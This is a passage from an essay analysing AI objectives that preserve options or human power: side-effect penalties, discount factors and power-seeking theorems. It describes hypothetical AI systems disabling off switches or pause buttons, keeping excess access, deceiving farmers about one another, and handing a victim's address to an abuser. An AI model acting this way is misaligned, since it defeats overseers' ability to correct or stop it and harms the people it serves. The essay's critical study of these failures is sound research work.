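| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 |
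| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so the first agent will return it if it gives the other's reward more than 1/90 the weight of its own. Letting the other go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the first agent will do so only if it gives the other's reward more weight than its own. The rewards total −58 in each of the last two rows, so the total doesn't determine who should wait.

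In another test, a garden lay on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through it. An agent that gave the owner no weight walked through. With a weight of 1, it went around. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, so a third agent lost the option of taking the shortest path and had to go around too.

The formula for combining people's outcomes matters as much as the weights. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had an agent decide where to leave a doll that other agents would come to play with. An agent that maximized the average outcome left it near most of the others. One that maximized the outcome of the worst-off agent left it where the farthest agent had the shortest possible walk. One that only avoided making anyone worse off than at the start didn't move the doll, because any move would have put it farther from somebody.

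This approach measures welfare as well as ability, so it needs a list of what others might want and how much they might want it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. If the garden's owner lost 200 points instead of 20, a weight of 1 would be enough to get the fence built. They also warn that someone could set the coefficients to harm particular people.

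### One bit each, or none and ten

The human power metric avoids part of the problem of scale by giving everyone's power, I, in bits. Heitzig and Potham combine the figures for different people as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and ξ is a number greater than 0. If every option is certain, a person with n options adds 1/n^ξ to the sum, and P rises as the sum falls. At ξ = 1, someone with no choice adds 1, someone with two options adds a half, and someone with 1,024 adds about a thousandth. People with little power therefore dominate the result.

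Two worlds have two people each. In the equal world, each person has 1 bit, or two options. In the unequal world, one person has 0 bits and the other has 10 bits, or 1,024 options.

| Rule for combining people | Equal world | Unequal world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up options | 4 | 1,025 | Unequal |
| Add up bits | 2 | 10 | Unequal |
| P with ξ = 0.5 | −0.5 | about −0.04 | Unequal |
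| P with ξ = 1 | 0 | about −0.001 | Equal |
| Look only at the least powerful person | 1 bit | 0 bits | Equal |

The switch happens when ξ is about 0.999. The worlds are the same in every row, so a designer can't use facts about them to choose the rule.

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how to weigh benefits to different people. Some add up benefits regardless of who receives them. Others hold a priority view, on which a benefit matters more the less its recipient already has. Still others think everyone has a right to some minimum that other people's gains can't outweigh.

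Even adding up bits gives some priority to people with few options. Going from one option to two is worth 1 bit, as is going from 512 to 1,024. Yang and colleagues' joint objective therefore favoured people with few options, although it weighted both people equally. Any ξ above 0 strengthens this priority. At ξ = 1, taking one option from a person who has many is outweighed only if somebody with twice as many gains at least five.

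In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice. At that value, no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can make up for reducing someone from two options to one. They connect this with minimal individual rights in work by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura.

At ξ = 1, a person's right to keep their last choice is weak, because it can give way when two other people gain. Suppose three people have two options each, so that the sum of one over each person's number of options is 1.5. If the system leaves one person with a single option and gives each of the others five, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so P rises. Heitzig and Potham's later paper shows that the protection holds against gains to k others who start with two options each, as long as k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains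 to 1,000 others requires ξ to be about 10, and protecting them against gains to eight billion requires about 33.

The drawback of raising ξ that far is that one person's gain can outweigh losses to many others. At ξ = 10, the system would let up to 60 people drop from four options to three so that one person could go from two to three. At ξ = 33, it would let more than 600,000 people do so. A right to a minimum number of options sets a threshold, which P lacks. Someone who believes in such a right need not accept these trades, since nobody in the example has fewer than two options.

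P also treats people as interchangeable, so an AI system's owner has no more claim on it than anyone else. Heitzig and Potham suggest softening this by having the system serve its owner but rule out actions that it expects to reduce total human power in the long run. This would leave the owner in charge of most everyday decisions while protecting bystanders, though a gain to one bystander could offset a small loss to another.

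Nobody has yet shown how P works in practice when people's interests conflict. The 2025 paper's experiment had one robot and one human, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large environments with real people.

### Who is in the population

The sum in P covers a set of humans that the designer supplies. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population ethics and who counts as human will arise at large scales. These questions are urgent because each additional person adds a positive amount to the sum and therefore lowers P.

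Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, so P is 0. One of them dies. If the designer removes her from the set of people counted, P rises to 1, so the system is rewarded for her death. If she stays in the set as someone with no choices, P falls to about −0.58. The designer therefore has to keep her in. But a baby who joins the set at birth also lowers P, which gives the system an incentive to discourage births. If the set contained everyone who might ever be born, each of them would count as powerless until birth, and the system would have an incentive to bring them all into existence.

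Dividing the sum by the number of people removes the effect of population size alone, but then adding someone with less power than average counts as making the world worse. Averaging also breaks one of Heitzig and Potham's conditions, that adding a person of unlimited power changes nothing. Philosophers who study the ethics of creating people disagree about all these implications.

A toddler can attain very few goals by herself, so the formula gives her a great deal of weight, but her parents close many options to her every day for good reason. A system that measured only her present power might oppose the lock on the medicine cabinet. Heitzig and Potham's system also looks ahead, so it would count the options she would lose by poisoning herself. Looking ahead would help less with piano lessons, which she may hate now and be glad of at twenty, or may never like. Heitzig and Potham mention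 an alternative that first combines each person's power over her lifetime and then compares people. The toddler's power later in life would then count in the comparison, so an old man with the same few options today might have a stronger claim.

People also have options together that none of them has alone. One speaker of a dying language can't keep it alive, and one worker can't hold a strike. P depends only on individuals' power, so dispersing the speakers across a country might barely affect it if each found work and friends. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest also measuring the power of groups to attain collective goals. But 20 people can form more than a million groups, and someone would have to decide which of them matter. Counting a church as a group protects its members' shared life, but it may also protect the power of its leaders over members who want to leave.

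The human power metric excludes animals by definition, whereas Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list even the climate and waterways among the "others" an agent might consider. Adding animals to P on equal terms would let them far outweigh people. If a farmer has 10 bits of power and 1,000 caged hens have none, then at ξ = 1 the hens contribute 1,000 to the sum and the farmer about 0.001, so the system would act almost entirely for the hens. Some people would welcome that. Anyone who thinks hens matter, but less than people, would need to give them a smaller weight, which P doesn't allow because it requires everyone to be interchangeable.

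If AI systems' options counted, anyone who could copy those systems could change the result. A company that ran 1,000 copies of an agent, each with few options of its own, would add 1,000 agents whose options the system had to look after. Leaving AI systems out avoids this, but it assumes that their options don't matter for their own sake, which some philosophers dispute.

Some members of the population will use their options to harm others. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal analysis, that their system would tend not to give people the means to do so, because its objective penalizes unequal power. Whether this tendency would be strong enough depends on how the system predicts people's behaviour. Because the system is goal-agnostic, it averages each person's behaviour over all the goals that person might have.

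Suppose a woman has moved away from a violent former husband, and each of them can attain eight goals with certainty. The husband asks the system for her address, which would let him attain a ninth. If he would use the address to trap her at home in pursuit of only one of his 100 possible goals, the system estimates that her chance of attaining each of her goals would fall from 100 to 99 per cent. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, the sum falls from 0.25 to about 0.24, so P rises and the system favours giving him the address.

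Any neighbour who knew the husband's history would refuse. The system could refuse too if its model of his behaviour gave more weight to his likely goal. Heitzig and Potham's compromise version, which gradually learns which goals people seem to have, could do this, but it would no longer be goal-agnostic.

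## Over what time options are kept

A child who starts school can do less with her mornings, but at twenty she will have far more to choose from. If an objective measures her options one year ahead, school counts as a loss, but if it measures them fifteen years ahead, school counts as a gain. The designer has to decide how far ahead to measure, using a fixed horizon or a discount factor.

A fixed horizon counts only what can happen within a set number of steps. A discount factor counts everything but gives less weight to each further step. With a factor of 0.9, an event about 7 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one. With 0.99 the weight halves after about 69 steps, and with 0.996 after about 173.

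### Steps and discount factors

Suppose a village is 10 steps away across a bridge. An agent could close the bridge, which would make the walk 60 steps, or flood the village, so that nobody could ever reach it again. The table shows how much of the village's reachability each action would remove.

| Discount factor | Loss from closing the bridge | Loss from flooding the village |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
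| 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a discount factor of 1, only permanent losses count, so closing the bridge carries no penalty. With 0.9, closing the bridge is penalized almost as heavily as flooding the village. With 0.5, the village was already too far away for either action to matter. A fixed horizon gives cruder results. Over 20 steps, both actions count as total losses, and over 100 steps, closing the bridge carries no penalty.

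Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability with discount factors of 0.99 and 1. The choice made little difference in the Sushi environment but mattered for the vase on the conveyor belt. They left out attainable utility preservation (AUP) with a discount factor of 1 because its values did not converge.

In AUP, a low discount factor makes the agent reluctant to move. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on a particular square. Each step away from that square multiplies the reward the agent could collect by the discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, one step away halves that amount, but with 0.996 it reduces it by 0.4 per cent. Turner and colleagues found that AUP heavily penalized mere movement when the factor was low. In the world with the crate, AUP worked best at about 0.996 and got worse closer to 1, because the agent then needed more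 experience to learn what it could attain.

The discount factor of 0.996 depends on how quickly an agent learns in a small gridworld with episodes of 20 steps, so it is no guide to how much the future should matter. The length of time it covers also depends on how long a step lasts. For a robot that acts once a second, a factor of 0.996 gives events just under three minutes away half the weight of immediate ones. For a system that acts once a day, the weight takes almost six months to halve. Making the robot act twice as often without changing the factor halves the time over which it protects people's options.

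Looking too few steps ahead can hide a large effect. In the off-switch world, the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing the two one step ahead therefore gives a penalty of only 1 before scaling, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. This is why the model-free version of AUP disabled its switch, while the version that planned nine steps ahead did not. Turner and colleagues report that the exact number of steps didn't matter as long as it covered the relevant events, so the designer has to know roughly how long problems take to appear.

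Researchers often calculate empowerment over a fixed number of steps, such as three in Yang and colleagues' gridworlds. A man in a walled courtyard with 64 places to stand has 6 bits of empowerment over either a few minutes or an hour. A woman on a railway platform with 4 places to stand has 2 bits over a few minutes, but about 8 over an hour if trains can take her to any of 256 stations. An assistant that maximized her empowerment over a few minutes would lead her from the platform into the courtyard. Heitzig and Potham also describe a discounted form of empowerment, which adds the information in the next action to a discounted value for the state that follows.

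### Four options now or eight later

Path A keeps 4 options open for ever. Path B leaves 1 option for 5 steps and 8 for ever after that. If the designer adds up the number of options at each step, discounted by γ, the totals are

A: 4 / (1 − γ)

B: (1 + 7γ⁵) / (1 − γ)

Suppose A keeps 4 options open at every step, while B keeps only 1 open for five steps and 8 from then on. If an agent adds up the number of options, discounting each step by γ, it prefers B when γ⁵ is greater than 3/7, or γ above about 0.844. If it adds up bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of options) instead, A gives 2 at every step, while B gives 0 for five steps and then 3. The totals are 2/(1 − γ) and 3γ⁵/(1 − γ), so it prefers B only when γ is above about 0.922. Counting in bits gives more weight to B's first five steps, because going from 4 options to 1 loses 2 bits and going from 4 to 8 gains only 1. With a fixed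 horizon and no discounting, B has the higher total from 9 steps if the agent adds up options and from 16 if it adds up bits.

Suppose B is five years of training for a profession. If a step is a year, even a discount factor of 0.922 is a steep discount of about 8 per cent a year, and most parents would be patient enough to choose B by either method. But a system that plans in days with a factor of 0.999 a day would choose A by either method, because the weight it gives to the future falls to 0.16 after five years. Since 0.999 looks like a smaller discount than 0.922, an engineer could easily set it without realising that it makes the system choose against training.

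In medicine the fixed horizon may be the patient's remaining life. Suppose a patient has 12 months to live with or without a treatment. Without it, she has 4 options each month. With it, she has only 1 option a month during 5 months in hospital, then 8 a month for the remaining 7. Adding up options favors treatment, 61 to 48, but adding up bits (the base-2 logarithm of each month's options) favors no treatment, 24 to 21. Patients who understand the prognosis correctly may still disagree about whether to accept the months in hospital.

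A family that saves in an ordinary account closes hardly any options, because the money remains available, but a pension that it can't touch for thirty years does restrict what it can do. A system with a short horizon would object to the pension and not to the ordinary account, even if the family chose the pension because it knew it would spend any money within reach.

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. He had almost no options during the song but all his usual ones afterwards, so a system that counts options over a period much longer than the song would tie him up. During the song he ordered his men to untie him, and a system that counts only present options would have obeyed. The first system would also tie up a passenger who had never asked for it, because this would affect her options in the same way. Most people accept tying Ulysses up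 because he asked for it, and a count of options over time doesn't include that request.

### Whether later options count for less

Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, which a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey (1928) helps to separate:

r = δ + θg

Here r is the yearly discount rate, g is the growth rate of income per head, and θ is how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. The term δ is the rate of pure time preference, a discount applied to benefits only because they come later. Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible".

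The dispute became prominent after the British government published the Stern Review on climate change in 2006. The review set δ at 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. The economist William Nordhaus objected that discount rates should match the returns people actually demand on their savings, and used a δ of 1.5 per cent. Before any allowance for growth, a benefit a century away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight at the lower rate and about 23 per cent at the higher rate.

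The philosopher Derek Parfit held that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". He pointed out that at an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, an effect on welfare next year counts more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years. He accepted that remoteness in time roughly correlates with morally important facts, but thought the correlation too rough to justify a discount rate. In her survey of the debate, the philosopher Hilary Greaves also treats pure time preference separately from the effects of growth and uncertainty.

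Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero, and suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons. These are reasons a person has because of her own ties, such as a mother's reason to care more for her children than for strangers. Parfit had objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. They also fit poorly with an AI system meant to serve everyone, since it has no children. A family's household robot might reasonably act on the family's ties, but a system that manages a river could hardly act on anyone's ties without favoring some generations over others.

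All these writers were mainly concerned with welfare or income. Parfit's argument applies to options in one respect. A woman in 2100 will have as much use for a choice of jobs as a woman today, so the date alone is no reason to give her choice less weight. The case for discounting because of growth applies less well. Richer descendants may care little about an extra brand of bread, but growth can't bring back an extinct orchid, and people with more leisure may miss it more.

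Adding up over time is also harder to justify for options than for welfare. Two years without pain are better than one. But someone who can start at any of four universities at any time in the next ten years doesn't have ten times as much choice as someone who must start this year, because each of them will go only once. Sums like those for paths A and B would give the first person a score ten times as high. A designer could instead count options only when a person would use them, but a goal-agnostic system lacks the information to tell when that will be.

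Uncertainty is a better reason for discounting, since a person may die or lose interest before she can use an option. But if the system's model of the world already includes those risks, adding a discount factor counts them twice.

### Too far ahead or not far enough

Over a long enough horizon, almost any act rules out some options. A town that builds a hospital on a field rules out any other use of the land for the next century, but leaving the field empty would rule out the hospital. A system that gave all these losses full weight would penalize every plan, including waiting.

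A very long horizon can also make real damage count for almost nothing. Suppose an agent breaks a vase that would have broken by itself 100 steps later. With the inaction rollouts that Krakovna and colleagues use, the loss is 1 − γ¹⁰⁰, which is almost 1 if γ is 0.9, about 0.63 if γ is 0.99, and only 0.01 if γ is 0.9999. Since nearly everything breaks eventually, a patient enough agent would have reason to protect very little.

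A short planning horizon leaves out losses that happen slowly. Suppose a system pumps water from an aquifer that will run dry in 30 years at the present rate. If it plans over a fixed horizon of nine years, it will not predict the dry wells until year 21, by which time a town may depend on the water. If it instead uses a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the dry wells count from the start, but at about 4 per cent of their full weight.

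A longer horizon may not help if the system uses the stepwise baseline, because each year the system compares what it predicts after one more year of pumping with what it predicts if pumping stops now. If the designer records only whether the wells have water, neither prediction includes a dry well until the last year.

### Three settings for time

Heitzig and Potham's human power metric has three parameters that concern time. The person's discount factor, γₕ, reduces the value of a goal for each step a person needs to reach it. The robot's discount factor, γᵣ, reduces the weight of everyone's power at later steps. The third, η, governs aversion to inequality over time. If Pₜ is everyone's combined power t steps from now, the total for one course of events is

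T = −log₂ Σₜ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−ηPₜ)

A larger η gives more weight to the times when people have the least power. In the earlier paper's locked-door experiment, both discount factors were 0.99 and η was 1.1.

Heitzig and Potham keep the discount factor γₕ below 1 because goals can become irrelevant over time. This is a sensible reason to discount, but they apply the same factor to all of a person's goals, even though a wish for lunch lapses sooner than a wish to be buried beside one's husband.

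The value of γₕ alone can settle the choice between A and B. Suppose a student on path B will have eight options in five steps, including the one she has now, and ζ is 2. With γₕ at 0.99, she has log₂(1 + 7 × 0.99¹⁰), or about 2.9 bits, on her first day. That is more than the 2 bits on path A, so her training doesn't count as a sacrifice, and the system chooses B whatever the other two settings are. With γₕ at 0.8, she starts with only about 0.8 bits, and the system has to weigh her early years of low scores against the higher scores that follow.

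The same factor, γₕ, affects how often the system asks a person to confirm an order. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and the system's objective counts only her power at the moment she starts. Asking her again catches mistakes but delays what she wants. If γₕ is 0.99, the system asks once. By their formula, it would ask twice at 0.999 and obey immediately below about 0.94. As γₕ approaches 1, the number of confirmations grows slowly but without limit.

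Heitzig and Potham require γᵣ to be below 1 because they adopt an axiom they call impatience, under which moving power to an earlier time always makes a course of events better. If people will have 1 bit of power in one year and 2 bits in another, it is better for the 2 bits to come first. Ramsey and Parfit would have reason to reject this axiom, since the two courses of events differ only in timing. Discounting also isn't needed to keep the total finite, as it may be for an endless sum, because Heitzig and Potham assume a world that ends after finitely many steps.

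They argue that their system would still avoid disempowering people in the far future, because a delay lowers the score of every action equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. This holds if the delay postpones all of people's goals alike, but not if people have ordinary power in the meantime. Ignoring γₕ, suppose a person has 2 bits, η is 1 and γᵣ is 0.9 a year. Losing all choice from now on lowers the total by 2 bits. The same loss a century from now lowers it by about 0.0001 bits, which even a small present gain would outweigh.

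Raising η makes the system less willing to accept bad years in exchange for good ones. For one person, with ξ at 1 and γₕ again left aside, path B wins only if γᵣ is above about 0.970 when η is 1, and above about 0.990 when η is 2. If a step is a year, Stern's δ corresponds to a factor of about 0.999 and Nordhaus's to about 0.985. B therefore wins under both factors when η is 1, but when η is 2 it wins only under Stern's, and A wins under Nordhaus's.

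*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* justifies this aversion on the grounds that a system should not trade present power against later power too freely. It prefers that two people have 1 and 2 bits of power and then swap, rather than both have 1 bit and then both have 2. Suppose two neighbours each owe a year of military service, which leaves each with 1 bit that year instead of 2. With ξ at 1 and no discounting, the system prefers that they take turns if η is above 1 and serve together if η is below 1.

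Each neighbour serves one year either way, so someone who thinks fairness concerns whole lives has no reason to prefer either arrangement. Heitzig and Potham's alternative metric, which combines each person's power over time before comparing people, would rank the two arrangements equally. They chose to combine power across people first for mostly pragmatic reasons, including that this gives a figure for everyone's present power and allows comparisons between generations. They add that economists who study growth and climate usually do the same, while philosophers of welfare more often start with whole lives.

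## Whether keeping options open rewards gaining power

If power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, an AI system designed to maximize its own options is designed to seek power, even if it has no hidden motive and its training has no fault. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Some would have an agent maximize its empowerment, while Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing it. Being able to do many things is a sensible aim for a small robot with no task, but it is a dangerous one for a system that could cut off a city's water.

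Most option-preserving objectives are less direct than this. Whether they reward gaining power depends on whether they count gains in options as well as losses, whose options they measure, and how far an agent with some other goal would seek power anyway.

### Three ways out of a hallway

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents whose goals may have nothing to do with options. They assumed that such an agent pursues its reward function perfectly, and they defined the power of a state s as

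POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent in a hallway has three ways out and can't return after taking one. One is a switch that turns it off permanently. The left door leads to a room with two spots, but the agent can stay on only one of them, because the other sends it straight back to that one. The right door leads to a room with two spots, and the agent can stay on either. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent's power is as follows.

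| Where the agent is | What it can do from then on | Power with γ at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Nothing | 0.50 |
| On the left room's resting spot | Stay there, or go back and forth | 0.59 |
| On a spot in the right room | Stay on either spot, or go back and forth | 0.67 |

An agent that is off gets the reward for that state, which averages 1/2. An agent in the right room can settle on the better of two spots, and the better of two random rewards averages 2/3.

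This measure resembles empowerment but can rank situations differently. Suppose two towns each offer a woman two places for lunch and two for the evening. In the first town she can combine any lunch with any evening, while in the second her choice of lunch determines where she spends the evening. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both towns, whether the designer looks ahead to lunch or to the evening, because she can reach two places either way. But the first town gives her more power in Turner and colleagues' sense, because some goals depend on both where she has lunch and where she spends the evening.

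The figures in the table depend on the distribution from which the rewards are drawn. If all the reward went to being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states.

Their theorems then need a symmetry condition. The futures available on the right must contain a copy of those available on the left, meaning that swapping the names of some states would turn every left-hand future into a right-hand one. The hallway meets this condition. Swapping the names of the left room's entrance and spots with those of the right room's turns anything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. The right room also offers one future with no counterpart on the left, staying on the second spot.

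If a reward function makes the left door strictly better, swapping its rewards in the same way makes the right door strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements favour the right door as the left. The same argument applies to the power of the two rooms. The result holds for every discount factor, provided the agent can reach each room only through its own door.

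If we ignore the left room and assume the agent is so patient that it cares only about where it ends up, the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the off state and the two right-hand spots in six ways. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent switches itself off in two cases and enters the right room in four. If the right room had 99 spots, the agent would switch itself off in one case in 100. Turner and colleagues apply a similar argument to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions would have the player avoid immediate death, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

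They also note that, by the same reasoning, an agent in a room with a vase tends not to break it straight away, because that would reduce what it can do later. This tendency lets AUP protect the vase using random goals, but it also gives an agent with a random goal a reason to avoid being switched off.

The action that leads to more power isn't always best for most goals, though. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. For a random goal, the second action is best two times in three, because the more powerful position is a detour for most goals.

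### What follows for real agents

Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. They also concede in a footnote that their use of "most" weights every rearrangement equally, although designers may be more likely to write some reward functions than others.

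That equal count is a weighting, and it has the same weakness as the count of states that gave the lamp in the shed so much influence. The philosopher David Thorstad demonstrates this in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a closed network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the right-hand room has two spots, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten, so a patient agent usually goes there and never leaves.

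Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma for anyone who fears power-seeking because of the theorems. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers can remove the threat by building one. If a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is hardly different from being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. The second answer is surely right, so predicting whether agents will resist shutdown requires knowing what they value.

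Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

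This is a strong objection to inferring behaviour from a count, but it assumes that training will give AI systems roughly decent values. Thorstad supports this assumption partly by asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. That is good evidence that it can state the moral objection, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave over a long task when nobody asks it a moral question.

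Trained agents also know less than optimal ones. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say a ticket buyer has the power to win. So they define a version of power that depends on which policies the agent knows. In their example, an agent faces a vast number of actions that lead to five possible endings. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its power is 0.5 while it acts blindly, 0.75 once it knows how to reach three of the endings, and about 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five. An agent can therefore gain power just by learning.

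Turner later doubted that the theorems were much use for forecasting. In a 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli, he presented the step from reward functions to trained agents' goals as "speculation". In an essay the same year, he argued that reward shapes an agent during training but that the agent need not adopt it as a goal. He has also written that he sometimes imagined retracting the original paper, because readers might take optimal policies as a guide to what training produces.

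Part of the original idea still holds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats each choice as a choice between sets of lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to every possible outcome. If one set contains all the lotteries in another and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

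Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option is more powerful. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all such cases without information about the agent's goals. He expects the theory to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow warns that one can define power so that it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that we can learn from even simple results, such as the result that agents will take risks for power.

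Much of this debate doesn't apply to an agent that maximizes its own options, because Thorstad's strongest objections concern agents whose goals nobody has specified. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent whose only goal is to have more options cares about neither. His argument still leaves open how far such an agent would go against people. Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. This protects people only while the agent gains more options by interacting with them than by overruling them.

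### When only losses count

Few designers would build an agent whose only goal is to maximize its own options. A more modest objective gives the agent a task and penalizes it for destroying options, as relative reachability does.

Suppose a security robot can open 4 of the 10 rooms in an office building and could copy a master key that opens them all. Copying the key puts nothing out of the robot's reach, so the loss-only penalty is 0. If the key saves the robot time worth 0.1, the robot copies it. The penalty doesn't reward the robot for having the key, but it also doesn't discourage the robot from getting it when it helps with the task, and keys, money and access help with a great many tasks.

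Measuring people's losses instead of the robot's would be of limited help, because copying the key doesn't reduce what anyone in the building can do. The occupants lose something only when the robot uses the key against them, for instance by locking them out, and by then the robot may be hard to stop. The penalty could apply earlier if the robot predicted that it would misuse the key, but a robot that expected to do so would already need correcting.

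With some baselines, a penalty that counts only lost options can give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent that is off can reach nothing by its own actions. If the designer compares its options with those it had in the starting state, and keeps adding penalties after someone switches it off, shutdown incurs the largest penalty of any side effect. Comparing with inaction avoids the problem when the shutdown would happen by default, because allowing it then brings no penalty, though the agent isn't penalized for preventing it either.

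A designer might still prefer to ignore gains, because ordinary work constantly produces them. After a robot clears a blocked corridor, it can reach more of the building, and so can everyone else.

### When gains count too

Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes the robot for copying the key. Suppose there are 10 auxiliary goals, one for standing in each room, and each is worth 1 if the robot can get into that room. The robot could get into 4 rooms if it did nothing and all 10 if it copied the key, a change of 6. AUP divides this by the 4 it could attain anyway, which gives a penalty of 1.5. With λ at 1, the robot copies the key only if doing so adds more than 1.5 to its task reward.

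The argument for penalizing an agent when it gains power is that it usually has to gain power before it can do great damage. AUP can therefore discourage a dangerous plan at the first step, without predicting what the agent would do later or whether anyone would object. This is useful if designers can't tell good intentions from bad ones. AUP gives an agent that might have been harmless the same penalty as one that would have done harm.

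AUP also discourages gains people want. A robot that charges its battery, fetches a ladder or learns a shorter route becomes better at achieving many goals. So does a research system that finds a cheaper way to make a medicine, because it could use the method for its own purposes. Lowering λ permits more of these gains, but it also reduces the penalty on the master key, because λ scales the penalty for every change equally. A designer who wants to allow the medicine but not the key needs different auxiliary goals or has to judge gains case by case.

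AUP also discourages an agent from giving up power. Suppose the robot already has the master key, and its owner asks for it back. Handing it over reduces the number of rooms the robot can enter from 10 to 4, so the penalty is 6/10, or 0.6. If the owner takes the key instead, there is no penalty, because the robot would have lost the key even if it had done nothing. An agent that starts with too much access therefore has a reason to keep it until someone removes it.

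Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent itself could do, so it can fail to count power that passes to something the agent sets up.

### When an AI system maximizes people's options

The human power metric rewards the system only for what people can attain, so the system's own power has value only as a means, though that value can be large. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who has y bits of power with a robot's help and x bits without it. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It expects the person to press them with fixed probabilities whenever she can. For most values of x, y and these probabilities, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

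Destroying the robot ends its help permanently, so the person loses y − x bits at every later moment. Pausing it removes the help only for a while, and being able to pause it adds to her options. But the robot also disables the pause button if it expects her to use either button too often, or if y − x is too large. As people come to depend more on the system, y − x grows and the system has less reason to let them stop it.

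The robot's calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong. A woman might want to destroy the robot because it has misunderstood what her life requires, or because its list of possible goals omits the ones she cares about most. The robot assigns probability q to her pressing the button and evaluates the result by the same measure she has come to distrust. Preventing its destruction may serve her well if the measure is sound, but if the measure is flawed, she loses the means of correcting it.

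Heitzig and Potham suggest that the designer force the system to assume it has a small chance, at each step, of turning into an agent that acts at random, or even one that minimizes human power. The system would then have a reason to avoid making people dependent on it and to preserve their ability to stop it.

The system may also gain power without aiming to. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that does research and tells a person everything it finds. She understands some of the results, but only the robot understands the rest, so its abilities grow faster than hers. In a footnote, they say it is debatable whether this is a problem if her power rises too.

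Heitzig and Potham also expect that the system might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose ten farmers share a well that will run dry unless most of them hold back, and each rightly expects the others to take too much. If farmers tend to do their part when others do, the system can save the well by persuading each farmer that the others are holding back. All ten can then attain more than if the system had told them the truth, so the metric scores the lie higher. The system also gains influence over the farmers' beliefs, which no term in the formula measures. Heitzig and Potham propose an extra penalty on the difference between what people believe about each other and what the system predicts. This would give the system a reason to share its predictions, but a designer who adds the penalty has decided that accurate beliefs matter for some reason other than power.

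### When everyone keeps the power they have

A designer who fears that someone will use an AI system to seize power might tell the system not to change the present distribution of power. This rule would stop a general from using the system to plan a coup, but it would also protect whoever is powerful when the rule takes effect, even though it seems to require no view about who deserves power.

Suppose one man owns the only ferry to an island and has 10 bits of power, while each of the 100 islanders has 2 bits. His share of the total is 10 out of 210, or about 4.8 per cent. By teaching the islanders new trades, an AI system could give each one more bit without reducing his power. His share would still fall to 10 out of 310, or about 3.2 per cent, so a rule that preserves each person's share of power would forbid the lessons.

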